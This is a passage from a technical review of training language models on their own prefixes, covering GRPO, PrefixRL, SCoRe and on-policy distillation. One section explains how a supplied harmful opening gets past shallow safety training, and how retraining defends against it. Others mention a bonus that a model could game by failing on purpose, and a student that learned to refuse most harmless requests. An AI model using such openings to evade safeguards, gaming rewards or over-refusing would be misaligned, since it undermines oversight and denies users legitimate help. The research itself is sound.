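| 2 | 17 × 6 = 92 | Checks the product, corrects it to 102, adds 5 | 107 | 1 | +1 |
| 4 | 17 × 6 = 92 | Adds 5 | 97 | 0 | −1 |

Ignoring GRPO's adjustment for answer length, the effect on each step is the sum of the advantages of the attempts that contain it. The wrong product "92" occurs in two successes and four failures, so its total is −2 and it becomes less likely. Once "92" is in the prefix, checking the product has a total of +2 and adding 5 straight away has a total of −4. The model therefore learns to make the mistake less often and to check after making it, without being given a target token to follow "92". If all eight attempts had made the mistake and some had repaired it, the effects on "92" would cancel out, and the whole update would come from the tokens after it.

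As in other sequence-level training, a pointless remark in a successful attempt would also become more likely, and such accidental effects average out only over many problems.

Wei and Kim proved that a model can learn to backtrack in a simple graph search from a reward given at the end. The graph has a fork with $W$ branches, and the target is at the end of one. Each branch has $K$ places where the path splits into $L$ parallel edges that meet again. The model has no information about which branch is correct, so it often reaches a dead end and must return to the fork. At each split on the way back, one edge leads toward the fork and $L$ edges lead back toward the dead end, so a model that picks edges at random keeps turning around.

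A model trained with SFT on the shortest correct paths never encounters a dead end in training. It still needs on the order of $WL^K$ steps to find the target, where $W$ is the number of branches, $K$ is the number of splits per branch and $L$ is the number of parallel edges. Reinforcement learning that rewards reaching the target and penalizes long paths reduces this to the order of $WK$. With $W=3$, $K=3$ and $L=5$, $WL^K$ is 375 and $WK$ is 9.

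When Wei and Kim used the trained model's paths as SFT examples for a fresh model, it learned to backtrack as efficiently as the trained one. SFT had failed earlier because its examples contained no dead ends, and it worked once they included some. However, the proof is for a one-layer model, and every attempt in this graph eventually reaches the target, so the model can always learn something from it.

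### When every attempt fails

If all the answers in a group are wrong, as can happen on a hard problem, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will get every answer wrong 99% of the time in a group of eight and 94% of the time in a group of 64.

Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this in *Reuse your FLOPs* with PrefixRL, which starts some attempts partway through a correct solution. They chose 1,000 mathematics problems on which a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had failed all 512 attempts, then kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each. They cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. The model trained on the 1,000 original problems and 3,000 versions that included part of a solution, and it learned only from the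 tokens it added.

Unlike scheduled sampling, PrefixRL sets no target for the next token. The model generates its own continuation of the prefix, and only the final answer is scored. Setlur and colleagues proved that if the prefixes come from correct solutions and some model of the same kind could write all of them, then any model that does best on the combined set of original and prefixed problems also does best on the originals.

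The strongest competing method used SFT on the same correct solutions and then ordinary reinforcement learning. With the same total computation, including the search for the first correct solutions, PrefixRL solved 45 percentage points more of the original training problems than this method. It needed about half the computation to match the method's performance, and it also did better on new competition problems. For the Llama model, prefixes from a Qwen model worked about as well as its own prefixes.

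Training only on problems with a head start also improved performance on the original problems, although this took longer when all the head starts were long. The model could also move away from the approach it was given. On one problem, many of the head starts mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first the model used it in nearly 90% of its continuations. As training went on, it used that theorem less and turned to another that had appeared in fewer than 2%.

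PrefixRL's prefixes come from successful solutions, so they give the model little practice with mistakes. For one in five training problems, Shen and colleagues instead had two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, begin the solutions, and trained the larger Qwen2.5-7B to finish them. A judge model rated most of the sampled beginnings as unhelpful or misleading.

These are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

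| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.8% | 72.2% |
| GRPO | 38.3% | 67.8% |
| GRPO with beginnings by Gemma-2-2B | 39.0% | 70.7% |
| GRPO with beginnings by Llama-3.2-1B | 38.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO with beginnings by Qwen2.5-7B itself | 38.1% | 68.8% |

Late in training, the model almost always found a correct answer within its eight attempts, even after a bad beginning, so it had learned to recover from another model's errors. But its single-attempt accuracy barely changed. Either this skill did not carry over to its own mistakes, or those mistakes were of a kind it still could not repair. The clearer benefit was in the range of problems the model could solve with many attempts. Ordinary GRPO had narrowed that range, and the beginnings written by Gemma restored about two thirds of the loss.

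### Mistakes and corrections in the pre-training text

Another approach is to train the model on examples of corrected mistakes before reinforcement learning, which can then build on them. Ordinary text contains few such examples. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether adding them to pre-training helps, using school-style mathematics problems generated by a program. Each solution calculates quantities one at a time, and the usual mistake is to start calculating a quantity before knowing the others it depends on. The program inserted such mistakes into correct solutions and followed each with a marker retracting it and then the correct step.

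All the models trained from scratch used the same number of training tokens, so those with more mistakes in their text were trained on fewer problems. The last column covers problems that need 23 operations, while the training problems needed at most 15.

| Training | Average over all tests | Problems with 23 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | 91.8% | 77.7% |
| False starts at a rate of 20% | 96.2% | 91.6% |
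| False starts at a rate of 50% | 97.5% | 93.6% |
| Correct solutions, then smallest LoRA update on false starts | 85.2% | 63.3% |
| Correct solutions, then best LoRA update on false starts | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| Correct solutions, then full training on false starts | 96.9% | 88.3% |

Training on mistakes followed by corrections did not lead the model to make mistakes often. With false starts at a rate of 20%, it withdrew fewer than 0.3 steps per problem on average, because a correct step was still the most likely one at each point. Leaving the false starts out of the loss made little difference.

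Ye and colleagues found that fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, did not teach the model to correct its errors. Training all of the model's parameters did, but it used as many tokens as the original pre-training. They concluded that pre-training data should include corrections. *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models* (2025) reports the same pattern in models that predict the amino acids in short protein fragments. Pre-training on errors and corrections helped, while a model that was only fine-tuned on them never used its correction marker.

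A related test suggests that recognizing an error is easier than correcting it. In a model trained only on correct solutions, internal states indicated with 99% accuracy whether a given quantity was ready to compute, but this accuracy was only about 60% on the model's own mistakes. When Ye and colleagues used this signal to make the model discard a bad step and try again, the model's accuracy on one set of 23-operation problems rose only from 78% to 80%.

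Real training text does not come with perfectly labeled mistakes, so Ye and colleagues also tried a substitute that is easier to produce. Their program made fake mistakes by taking the opening of a later step in the same solution and inserting it too early. A 10% rate of fake mistakes raised the average to 95.5%, but a 50% rate lowered it to 74.6%, probably because some of the fake mistakes were valid steps.

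In all these experiments a program wrote the mistakes and the models trained by teacher forcing, so exposure to errors can help even when they are not the model's own. One result weakens the view that such training must come early. In *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), a small Qwen3 model scored 50.4% on Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks, after fine-tuning on searches that included failed paths, and 29.4% after fine-tuning on correct solutions only. Backtracking helped with just over 11% of the nearly 700 puzzles that only the model trained on failed paths solved, so most of the gain must have another source. A model can also learn from failed paths which moves to avoid, so it may have made fewer mistakes.

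### Why stored corrections fall short

Fine-tuning on corrections also works less well when the model's own mistakes differ from those in the data. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* by giving the model two attempts at each problem. After the first attempt, a prompt tells the model that there might be an error and asks it to correct the solution if necessary, without revealing whether the solution was right.

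They first tried SFT on corrections collected from the original model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. One dataset contained the model's own successful corrections, and another paired wrong solutions with right ones. As it trained on the pairs, the model got better at correcting the original model's first attempts but worse at correcting its own new ones, because its mistakes no longer matched those in the data. The difference between these two results directly measures what goes wrong with off-policy corrections.

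A coding test gave the same result. After SFT on pairs, Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3%. But revising its own programs lowered its accuracy from 56.1% to 54.3%.

Training on fresh first attempts solves this problem but leaves another. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts, the model learned to give a good first answer and then leave it unchanged. On the training problems, this gets as much reward as learning to correct mistakes.

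Their method, SCoRe, has two stages to prevent that. In the first stage, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a KL penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would write. The model therefore keeps making its usual mistakes and has something to correct. In the second stage both attempts earn rewards, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and the second receives a bonus for progress:

$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

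With $\alpha = 2$, for example, the second attempt earns 3 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 1 for keeping a right answer, and −2 for spoiling one. On paper, the model could then earn most by failing on purpose and correcting itself, but its first attempts in fact became more accurate. These are the results on 500 competition problems:

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
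|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| SFT on its own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| SFT on pairs of wrong and right solutions | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

In mathematics, revising lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 points and raised that of SCoRe's model by 4.4, a difference of 15.6 points. Of that difference, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 came from correcting more wrong answers. SCoRe's model had fewer wrong answers to correct, but the share it corrected still rose only from about 10% to 14.5%. The model therefore mainly learned when to leave its answer alone. In code, it did learn to correct wrong answers, as the share of problems that went from wrong to right rose from 7.9% to 15.2%.

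Replacing reinforcement learning in the second stage with SFT on successful attempts lowered the final score from 64.4% to 58.4%. Removing either the first stage or the bonus lowered it by two or three points.

Adding more corrections to an SFT dataset does not seem to help much either. *First Try Matters* (2025) built five datasets from solutions to the same 6,000 problems. The share of solutions that corrected a wrong answer along the way ranged from none to all, but the resulting models differed in accuracy by at most 1.7%. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate at which such models turned wrong answers into right ones stayed at 3% to 5% whatever the mixture.

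Zhao and colleagues explain this by dividing a model's behavior into writing solutions and deciding whether to keep them. A solution may take hundreds of tokens and the decision only one, so the loss in SFT comes almost entirely from the writing. A reward for the final answer depends equally on both. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the update in reinforcement learning is also a sum over tokens, and just as few of them are decisions. Still, in their arithmetic experiments, reinforcement learning improved the decisions more than the writing.

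### Openings that the model would not write itself

Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers covers only the prefixes that the model writes. Safety training shows what this can leave out. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A Llama 2 base model without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of their test requests. When they began its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. A model can therefore become safe in ordinary use just by learning to open with a refusal.

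Training does little to prepare a model for answers to harmful requests that don't open with a refusal, for instance because someone else supplied the first words. People who write SFT examples don't write answers that start to comply and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that consistently opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no training in how to continue from one.

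Qi and colleagues filled this gap by retraining a chat model on 256 examples that end in a refusal. In half the cases the refusal came at once, and in the other half it followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The loss on these examples covered only the refusal, and the training mix included ordinary requests to keep the model useful. After a harmful opening of ten tokens, the original model produced a harmful answer 51.5% of the time and the retrained model 2.9%. The win rate on ordinary requests fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

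These off-policy, unnatural examples worked because they covered prefixes that neither people nor the model would produce. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that the remedy is incomplete because harmful text can enter an answer at any point, and proposes training against the most damaging insertions.

### Where "wait" comes from

Reasoning models often write "Wait" and then go back over a step. Kou and colleagues traced the word through 120 model versions and found that it comes mostly from the training text, although developers have usually credited reinforcement learning. They examined 18 cases in which a developer had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that almost never wrote "wait". Accuracy on a mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the 18 cases the word remained almost absent. Similar phrases, such as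 "hold on" and "let me check", did not take its place.

| Model | Training step | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning only | 0 | under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | SFT on a reasoning model's solutions | under 0.01 | 3.25 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Mid-training | 0.04 | 4.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 5.07 | 12.68 |

Reinforcement learning can amplify a habit the model already has, as the last row shows, but this depends on the training recipe. A different version of GRPO from the same OLMo base did not amplify it, and another run removed the word after fine-tuning had introduced it.

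A model that writes "wait" more often does not necessarily correct its errors better. One OLMo 3 solution contained "wait" 36 times, including before the remark that 2 is 2/1. To test what the word signals, Kou and colleagues inserted an arithmetic error into a correct solution and compared how often the model wrote "wait" or a similar word after the incorrect and correct versions. After reinforcement learning, OLMo 3 distinguished errors from correct steps better, but it also became more likely to write such words in general.

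*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) looks at backtracking, where a model changes course in its reasoning, rather than at one word. It compared a base model with two fine-tuned versions on 80 physics problems, with 100 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning left total backtracking about the same but shifted it toward problems the model could solve. SFT reduced backtracking in both successful and failed attempts.

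*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that, at every stage of training it examined, models rarely change course while reasoning and are usually less accurate when they do. This may be partly because they change course more often on problems they find hard. Reinforcement learning seems to affect when and how often a model backtracks more than it creates the habit. When the base model lacks that habit, most of the improvement in accuracy comes without the model saying that it is correcting itself.

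## How does on-policy distillation correct a student on its own prefixes?

Reinforcement learning trains a chat model on its own prefixes but usually gives it only one score for a whole answer. In on-policy distillation (OPD), a teacher model reads what the student has written and provides a signal at every token.

### One training step

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a report that the AI company published in October 2025, describes a simple version:

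1. The student writes answers to a batch of prompts, as it would in use.
2. The teacher reads each answer and computes its own next-token probabilities at every position.
3. A program measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at each position.
4. An update to the student's parameters reduces that distance, and the updated student writes the next batch.

The smaller student generates text token by token, which is slow, and the teacher only processes that text in one parallel pass. Training can also use unfinished answers because it doesn't require a final score.

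If $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher, the loss is the reverse KL at each position, added up over the student's own text:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)\right]$$

The update treats the prefixes as fixed, so it changes the student's prediction after each prefix without accounting for how that prediction would affect later prefixes.

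Suppose the student has written "She opened the the" and only three tokens can follow. The last column shows the direction and relative size of the update to the scores that the student turns into probabilities.

| Next token | Student | Teacher | log(teacher/student) | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| door | 0.30 | 0.90 | +1.10 | +0.85 |
| window | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.22 | +0.15 |
| the | 0.60 | 0.02 | −3.40 | −1.00 |

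The reverse KL is $-(0.30 \times 1.10 - 0.10 \times 0.22 - 0.60 \times 3.40) \approx 1.73$. For a token with student probability $q$ and teacher probability $p$, the change in score is $q\,(\log(p/q) + 1.73)$. "Window" rises a little, although its student probability is already slightly too high, because the probability that "the" loses must go to the other tokens. Scheduled sampling would have trained the student to write "slowly" here, the word at that position in the original sentence. The teacher's probabilities favor "door", which continues the damaged sentence sensibly.

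Thinking Machines Lab simplifies this further by using only the token that the student wrote. The value in the fourth column serves as that token's advantage in an ordinary reinforcement learning update. If the student wrote "the", the advantage is −3.40. Over many samples, the average update is the same as in the last column, but each update is noisier. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog post about a paper on failures of the method, describes this sampled version as brittle on long texts. Other versions compare the two models on the whole vocabulary or on the most probable tokens.

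### What changes from DAgger

Thinking Machines Lab names DAgger as an inspiration for on-policy distillation (OPD). In both methods, the student acts and the expert judges the states the student reaches, but the labels and the loss differ. DAgger labels each state with a single action and keeps using the data from every round. In OPD, the teacher supplies a probability for every token, and the loss measures the distance between the teacher's and the student's distributions. OPD also discards each batch after use.

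The sampled version doesn't provide a label in DAgger's sense because it scores only the token the student chose, so it can't teach tokens the student never tries. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, prove that reverse KL has a related problem even when it is computed over whole distributions. Its gradient can almost vanish while the student's distribution is still far from the teacher's.

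In the three-token example, suppose the student gives "door" and "window" a probability of 0.001 each and "the" 0.998, while the teacher stays the same. Reverse KL then raises the score of "door" by only 0.011. Forward KL, whose update is the teacher's probability minus the student's, raises it by 0.90, about 80 times as much.

Strauss and colleagues compared distillation with reverse KL and forward KL on code that used programming interfaces published after the student's release. The student had trouble learning the new interfaces with reverse KL but learned them with forward KL. When the student already had some skill at a task, reverse KL worked as well or better, especially if the teacher was much larger. This dependence on prior skill is one reason developers usually fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers first.

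### From ImitKD to GKD

Lin, Wohlwend and colleagues (2020) adapted DAgger to text generation in *Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning*, calling the method ImitKD. They first checked that a teacher can usefully continue a student's prefix. The student, a small recurrent network, began translations from German into English, and the teacher, a larger transformer, completed them. The resulting translations scored 31.4 BLEU, compared with 28.6 for the student alone and 33.8 for the teacher alone, so the teacher closed about half the gap between them.

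ImitKD starts training mostly on existing translations and replaces more and more of them with the student's own. It replaces whole sentences, whereas scheduled sampling replaces single tokens, and the teacher labels every position with its top choice or its full distribution. These are BLEU scores for a three-layer student whose teacher scored 34.4:

| Prefixes in training | One correct token per position | Teacher's full distribution |
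|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 30.0 | 34.2 |
| Teacher's translations | 33.0 | 34.3 |
| Human and student translations | 34.1 | 34.8 |

Training on the student's own prefixes added only about half a point when the labels were full distributions. Replacing the human's token with the teacher's distribution added 4.2 points on human prefixes alone, so most of the improvement over ordinary training came from the richer label. The student's own prefixes still helped in both columns. In a separate comparison with single-token labels, they helped most on long sentences, as one would expect if errors accumulate.

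*MiniLLM* (2023) replaced forward KL with reverse KL, computed over whole responses, and reported lower exposure bias and better long texts than standard distillation. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) note that MiniLLM needs several tricks to keep training stable, including some that control noise and bias in response length.

Strauss and colleagues found another problem with a loss over whole responses. Such a loss favors tokens after which the student and teacher happen to agree, even if the teacher would rarely choose those tokens. In their experiment, a student with 1.7 billion parameters learned to refuse nearly all the harmless requests in a set, although its teacher refused only 17.5% of them. Losses that treat each token separately did not have this effect.

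Agarwal and colleagues used such a loss in generalized knowledge distillation, or GKD:

$$L(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[D(x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}[D(x)]$$

Here $D(x)$ is the average distance between the teacher's and student's next-token probabilities along text $x$, and $\lambda$ is the share of training text that the student writes. At $\lambda = 0$ training is ordinary distillation, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is fully on-policy. The distance can be forward KL, reverse KL or something in between. Reverse KL worked best for following general instructions, but no choice was best for every task.

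The teacher was a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters, and the students had between 77 million and 800 million. All had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. On-policy GKD then improved the students 2.1 times as much as standard distillation did in summarization, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in school mathematics. In the mathematics experiments, training on text newly generated by the student took about twice as much computation as training on stored text.

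GKD can vary $\lambda$ while keeping the loss and the teacher fixed, which makes it a fairly clean test of whether a student's own prefixes help. In mathematics, accuracy generally rose with the share of student-written solutions once that share passed a quarter. However, the fixed dataset had only about 5,300 solutions, so training at $\lambda = 0$ repeated each one roughly 240 times, while the student's solutions were new every time. Some of the benefit may have come from fresh text rather than from the student's own prefixes. This matters less in summarization, where a full training run repeated the fixed data only about six times and the student's own prefixes still gave better results.

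### Accuracy and computing costs

Thinking Machines Lab applied OPD to Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The researchers first fine-tuned it on 400,000 solutions by a reasoning model, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. They then compared ways to reach 70%:

| Further training | AIME 2024 | Additional arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on 1.6 million more solutions | about 70%, extrapolated | $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ |
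| The same, including the cost of writing the solutions | about 70%, extrapolated | $4.9 \times 10^{21}$ |
| On-policy distillation for 150 steps | 70% | $1.7 \times 10^{20}$ |

By this count, SFT takes 9 to 30 times as much compute as OPD. The estimate for SFT assumes that its earlier trend would have continued. The comparison also leaves out the first 400,000 solutions, which both methods need. With those included, SFT takes about 3.5 to 4.5 times as much compute, which is still a large difference.

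To compare OPD with reinforcement learning more directly, Thinking Machines Lab trained the base model by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the teacher's accuracy in fewer than ten steps, with 50 to 100 times less computation overall. This measures how quickly a student can copy a known strategy, whereas reinforcement learning had to find that strategy from scores that carry little information per answer.

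The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the developer's own comparison for an 8-billion-parameter model. GPQA is a test of graduate-level science questions.

| Training | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, at least one of 64 attempts | GPQA | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on teachers' answers | 55.0% | 90.0% | 55.6% | – |
| … then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
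| … then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

OPD gave better results than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the GPU hours, and also widened the range of problems the model could solve at all. Both methods train on the student's own prefixes, so exposure bias can't explain OPD's lead. The lead must come from the teacher, which supplies a signal at every token and can solve problems the student cannot. The GPU hours don't include training the teacher.

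### Which released models use it

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for the smaller models in a family that handles both images and text. The small model first trains on answers written by larger models, then writes its own answers and learns from the teacher's probabilities. Alibaba calls this strong-to-weak distillation.

Other developers seem to have adopted the method in 2026. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) cites the report on NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2, whose title includes "multi-domain on-policy distillation" as part of the model's training. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites Xiaomi's report on MiMo-V2-Flash as an example of the method. Strauss and colleagues call OPD a core component of post-training and list a report by the Kimi team among works that use it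 to combine several expert models into one. For this use, the student need not be smaller than its teachers. A developer can train separate experts in, say, mathematics and code, then have each expert grade the same student in that expert's field.

### When the teacher would not have written the prefix

OPD assumes that the teacher's probabilities are a good guide on any prefix the student generates. An example from Thinking Machines Lab shows why this often works and where it may fail. A puzzle asks about ice cubes in a frying pan, and the answer is zero because they melt. The student, a 4-billion-parameter model, treats it as plain arithmetic. The teacher, which solves the puzzle correctly by itself, gives low probabilities to the tokens that begin the student's misleading phrases, but not to the student's wrong final answer, because that answer follows from the reasoning before it.

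Most of the penalty therefore falls on the decisions that caused the error, as it should. But by the end of the answer, the teacher no longer assigns higher probability to true continuations. Ross and Bagnell's example is similar, because a car that has already driven off the cliff can easily match the expert by going straight.

*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* measured how far into a student's answer a teacher can still help, by having the teacher finish partial answers. When the student had written only a short prefix, the teacher often reached the right result, but its accuracy fell quickly toward the student's own as the prefix grew longer. Even the teacher often cannot recover from a long prefix, and DAgger likewise doesn't help when its expert cannot recover.

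The same paper then trained a Qwen3-0.6B student with a 4-billion-parameter teacher, applying the training signal to only part of each answer. Training on the first 30% of the tokens worked at least as well as training on all of them, while training on the last 30% taught the student almost nothing. The paper attributes the weak result from the last 30% to worse supervision at later positions. Another explanation is that later tokens mostly carry out decisions made earlier, so even perfect labels there would change few results. Both probably play a part, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

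Its remedy gives more weight to tokens that come before the two models have disagreed much. If $A_k$ is the log of the teacher's probability for token $k$ minus the log of the student's, the weight at position $t$ of an answer with $T$ tokens is

$$w_t = 1 + \gamma\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{k<t}|A_k|}{\sum_{k<T}|A_k|}\right)$$

With the default $\gamma = 0.5$, the weight starts at 1.5 and falls to 1. It reaches 1.25 when half of the answer's total disagreement has accumulated, which may happen early in one answer and late in another. In an ablation, weights that fell linearly gained 0.7 points on AIME 2025, compared with 5.6 for the adaptive weights.

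After ten training steps, a 4-billion-parameter student with a 30-billion-parameter teacher scored 49.3% on AIME 2025 with the weights and 42.4% without them. By the end of training, the scores were 49.7% and 48.0%. The weights mainly speed up learning, since ordinary OPD largely catches up. This suggests that poor labels late in an answer waste training effort more than they do lasting damage.

The results for different teachers fit this view. With ordinary OPD, the same student averaged 52.0% on five mathematics and coding tests after ten steps with the 30-billion-parameter teacher, and 54.0% with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. By the end of training, it did better with the larger teacher, averaging 55.3% compared with 54.3% with the smaller one. A stronger teacher can teach the student more, but its way of solving a problem may be further from what the student writes at first.

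### Going back to the last good step

In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe the problem as a "dual exposure bias". The student has exposure bias, and the teacher has a reversed form of it because grading the student's text also exposes the teacher to unfamiliar prefixes.

Part of their evidence is weak. They show that the student is consistently more confident in the tokens it wrote than the teacher is. But averaged over the student's own samples, that difference in log probability is the reverse KL, which can't be negative, so the gap would appear with any teacher that differs from the student, even a perfect one. They also show that the teacher's predictions after student text and after its own text grow further apart with length, but two different solutions have different next tokens anyway. The falling accuracy of the teacher's completions is better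 evidence.

Their remedy, MOTAB, lets the student write while a program checks each reasoning step. A step with $n$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ gets the score

$$V = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \pi_T(y_i \mid \text{prefix})\right)$$

The score $V$ is the geometric mean of the teacher's token probabilities. Four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 score 0.44, and lowering the last probability to 0.01 reduces the score to 0.24. The program accepts the step if $V$ is at least $\gamma_0 e^{-\alpha H}$, where $H$ is the teacher's entropy, so the threshold is lower where the teacher spreads probability over several continuations. The best value of $\gamma_0$ was 0.3. When the entropy is near zero, the threshold is close to 0.3, so a score of 0.44 passes and a score of 0.24 fails.

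When a step fails, the real mistake may lie further back. The program looks for the step where the score dropped most sharply and returns to the text before it, a prefix from which the teacher can still continue. The teacher writes a new continuation from there. The student then trains by SFT on an example containing its own flawed attempt, a word such as "However", and the teacher's continuation. Ye and colleagues similarly trained models on false starts followed by corrections, but they used a program to generate the mistakes instead of taking them from a student's own attempts.

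With Qwen3-32B as the teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student, MOTAB averaged 66.6% on mathematics tests, SFT 52.8%, and the best competing method 59.4%. In that method the teacher immediately replaces anything by the student that it finds too unlikely. A separate test with smaller models compared MOTAB with ordinary OPD on the teacher's most probable tokens:

| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH |
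|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 18.8% | 21.3% | 69.0% |
| On-policy distillation | 32.9% | 30.4% | 79.2% |
| MOTAB | 33.8% | 31.7% | 79.0% |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems and each model attempted each problem eight times, so the difference there is two attempts out of 240. OPD did practically as well as MOTAB, which was designed to avoid OPD's main weakness. Either the teacher's bad labels did little harm in this case, or MOTAB has drawbacks that cancel its benefit. One possible drawback is that MOTAB stores its training examples, so they no longer match the student's mistakes once the student has changed. Wang, Yan and colleagues also report that MOTAB needs much less time and memory than OPD, which may be a stronger reason to use it.

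### Hard and soft labels on the teacher's own text

It is also possible to avoid the problem by never leaving the teacher's text. In *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, Wang and colleagues train only on prefixes by the teacher and try to reduce exposure bias through the choice of label. A hard label is one token sampled from the teacher, and a soft label is its full distribution. They mix the two losses:

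$$\ell = \lambda\,\ell_{\text{soft}} + (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{hard}}$$

With forward KL and unlimited data, hard and soft labels would lead to the same student, so any benefit from mixing them has to come from limited data and limited capacity. Wang and colleagues explain the benefit by dividing prefixes into bridges, where the next token must be exactly right, such as a plus sign in a derivation, and gardens, where many tokens will do, such as "excellent" or "great" in a review. Hard labels push the student toward a single token, which lowers the risk of a fatal error at a bridge, while soft labels preserve variety in the gardens.

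Bridges aren't labeled in real text, so the method has to guess where they are. One version sets $\lambda$ to 1 minus the teacher's highest probability. If the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.95, the soft label gets a weight of only 0.05. The most successful version also changes the hard loss by adding an estimate of how risky each token is.

| Average over four benchmarks | Hard labels | Soft labels | Fixed mixture | Risk-based mixture |
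|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 3B | 52.5% | 51.9% | 53.6% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3, 8B to 1B | 16.4% | 23.3% | 24.2% | 26.3% |

The mixture made the student match the teacher less closely on the teacher's prefixes than soft labels alone did, but it reduced the measured exposure bias by more than enough to compensate. With the Qwen pair, the fixed mixture also scored 1.43% higher than on-policy distillation and took 9.7 times fewer resources to train.

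This is the strongest evidence among these results against the idea that a student must train on its own prefixes. But two of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, where an early error is generally less likely to spoil a long solution than in competition mathematics. Mixed labels also improved OPD when the student wrote the prefixes, so developers can combine the two approaches.

### Using the same model as the teacher

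A laboratory with the strongest available model has no better teacher to distill from. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* argues that a high-scoring teacher may not be enough, because on-policy distillation succeeds only if the teacher and student reason in compatible ways and the teacher can do something the student hasn't already seen in training. In self-distillation, the teacher is a version of the student, so the first condition is easy to meet, but giving the teacher something new is difficult.

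The teacher can be a copy of the student that has had extra training. Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of a model on school mathematics, which raised its score from 14.4% to 20.5%, and then used that copy to teach the original model. After distillation, the student scored higher than its teacher.

An earlier version of a model can also restore skills that later training has damaged. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on its internal company documents, mixed with some chat data, and then distilled from the original Qwen3-8B on ordinary chat prompts:

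| Model | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents and chat data | 36% | 79% |
| … then on-policy distillation from the original | 41% | 83% |

Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own answers does not work as a substitute for on-policy distillation. When Thinking Machines Lab tried it with Qwen3-32B, the model became worse at following instructions. This may be because each finite batch shifts the model slightly, so the stored answers no longer quite match what it would generate. In on-policy distillation, the model keeps generating new answers, and training moves it back toward a fixed teacher.

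The teacher can even have exactly the same parameters if its prompt contains extra information $c$, such as a worked solution or feedback on an earlier attempt. With $x$ as the problem, $y$ as the student's answer and $\bar\theta$ as a copy of the parameters that the update leaves unchanged, the loss becomes

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

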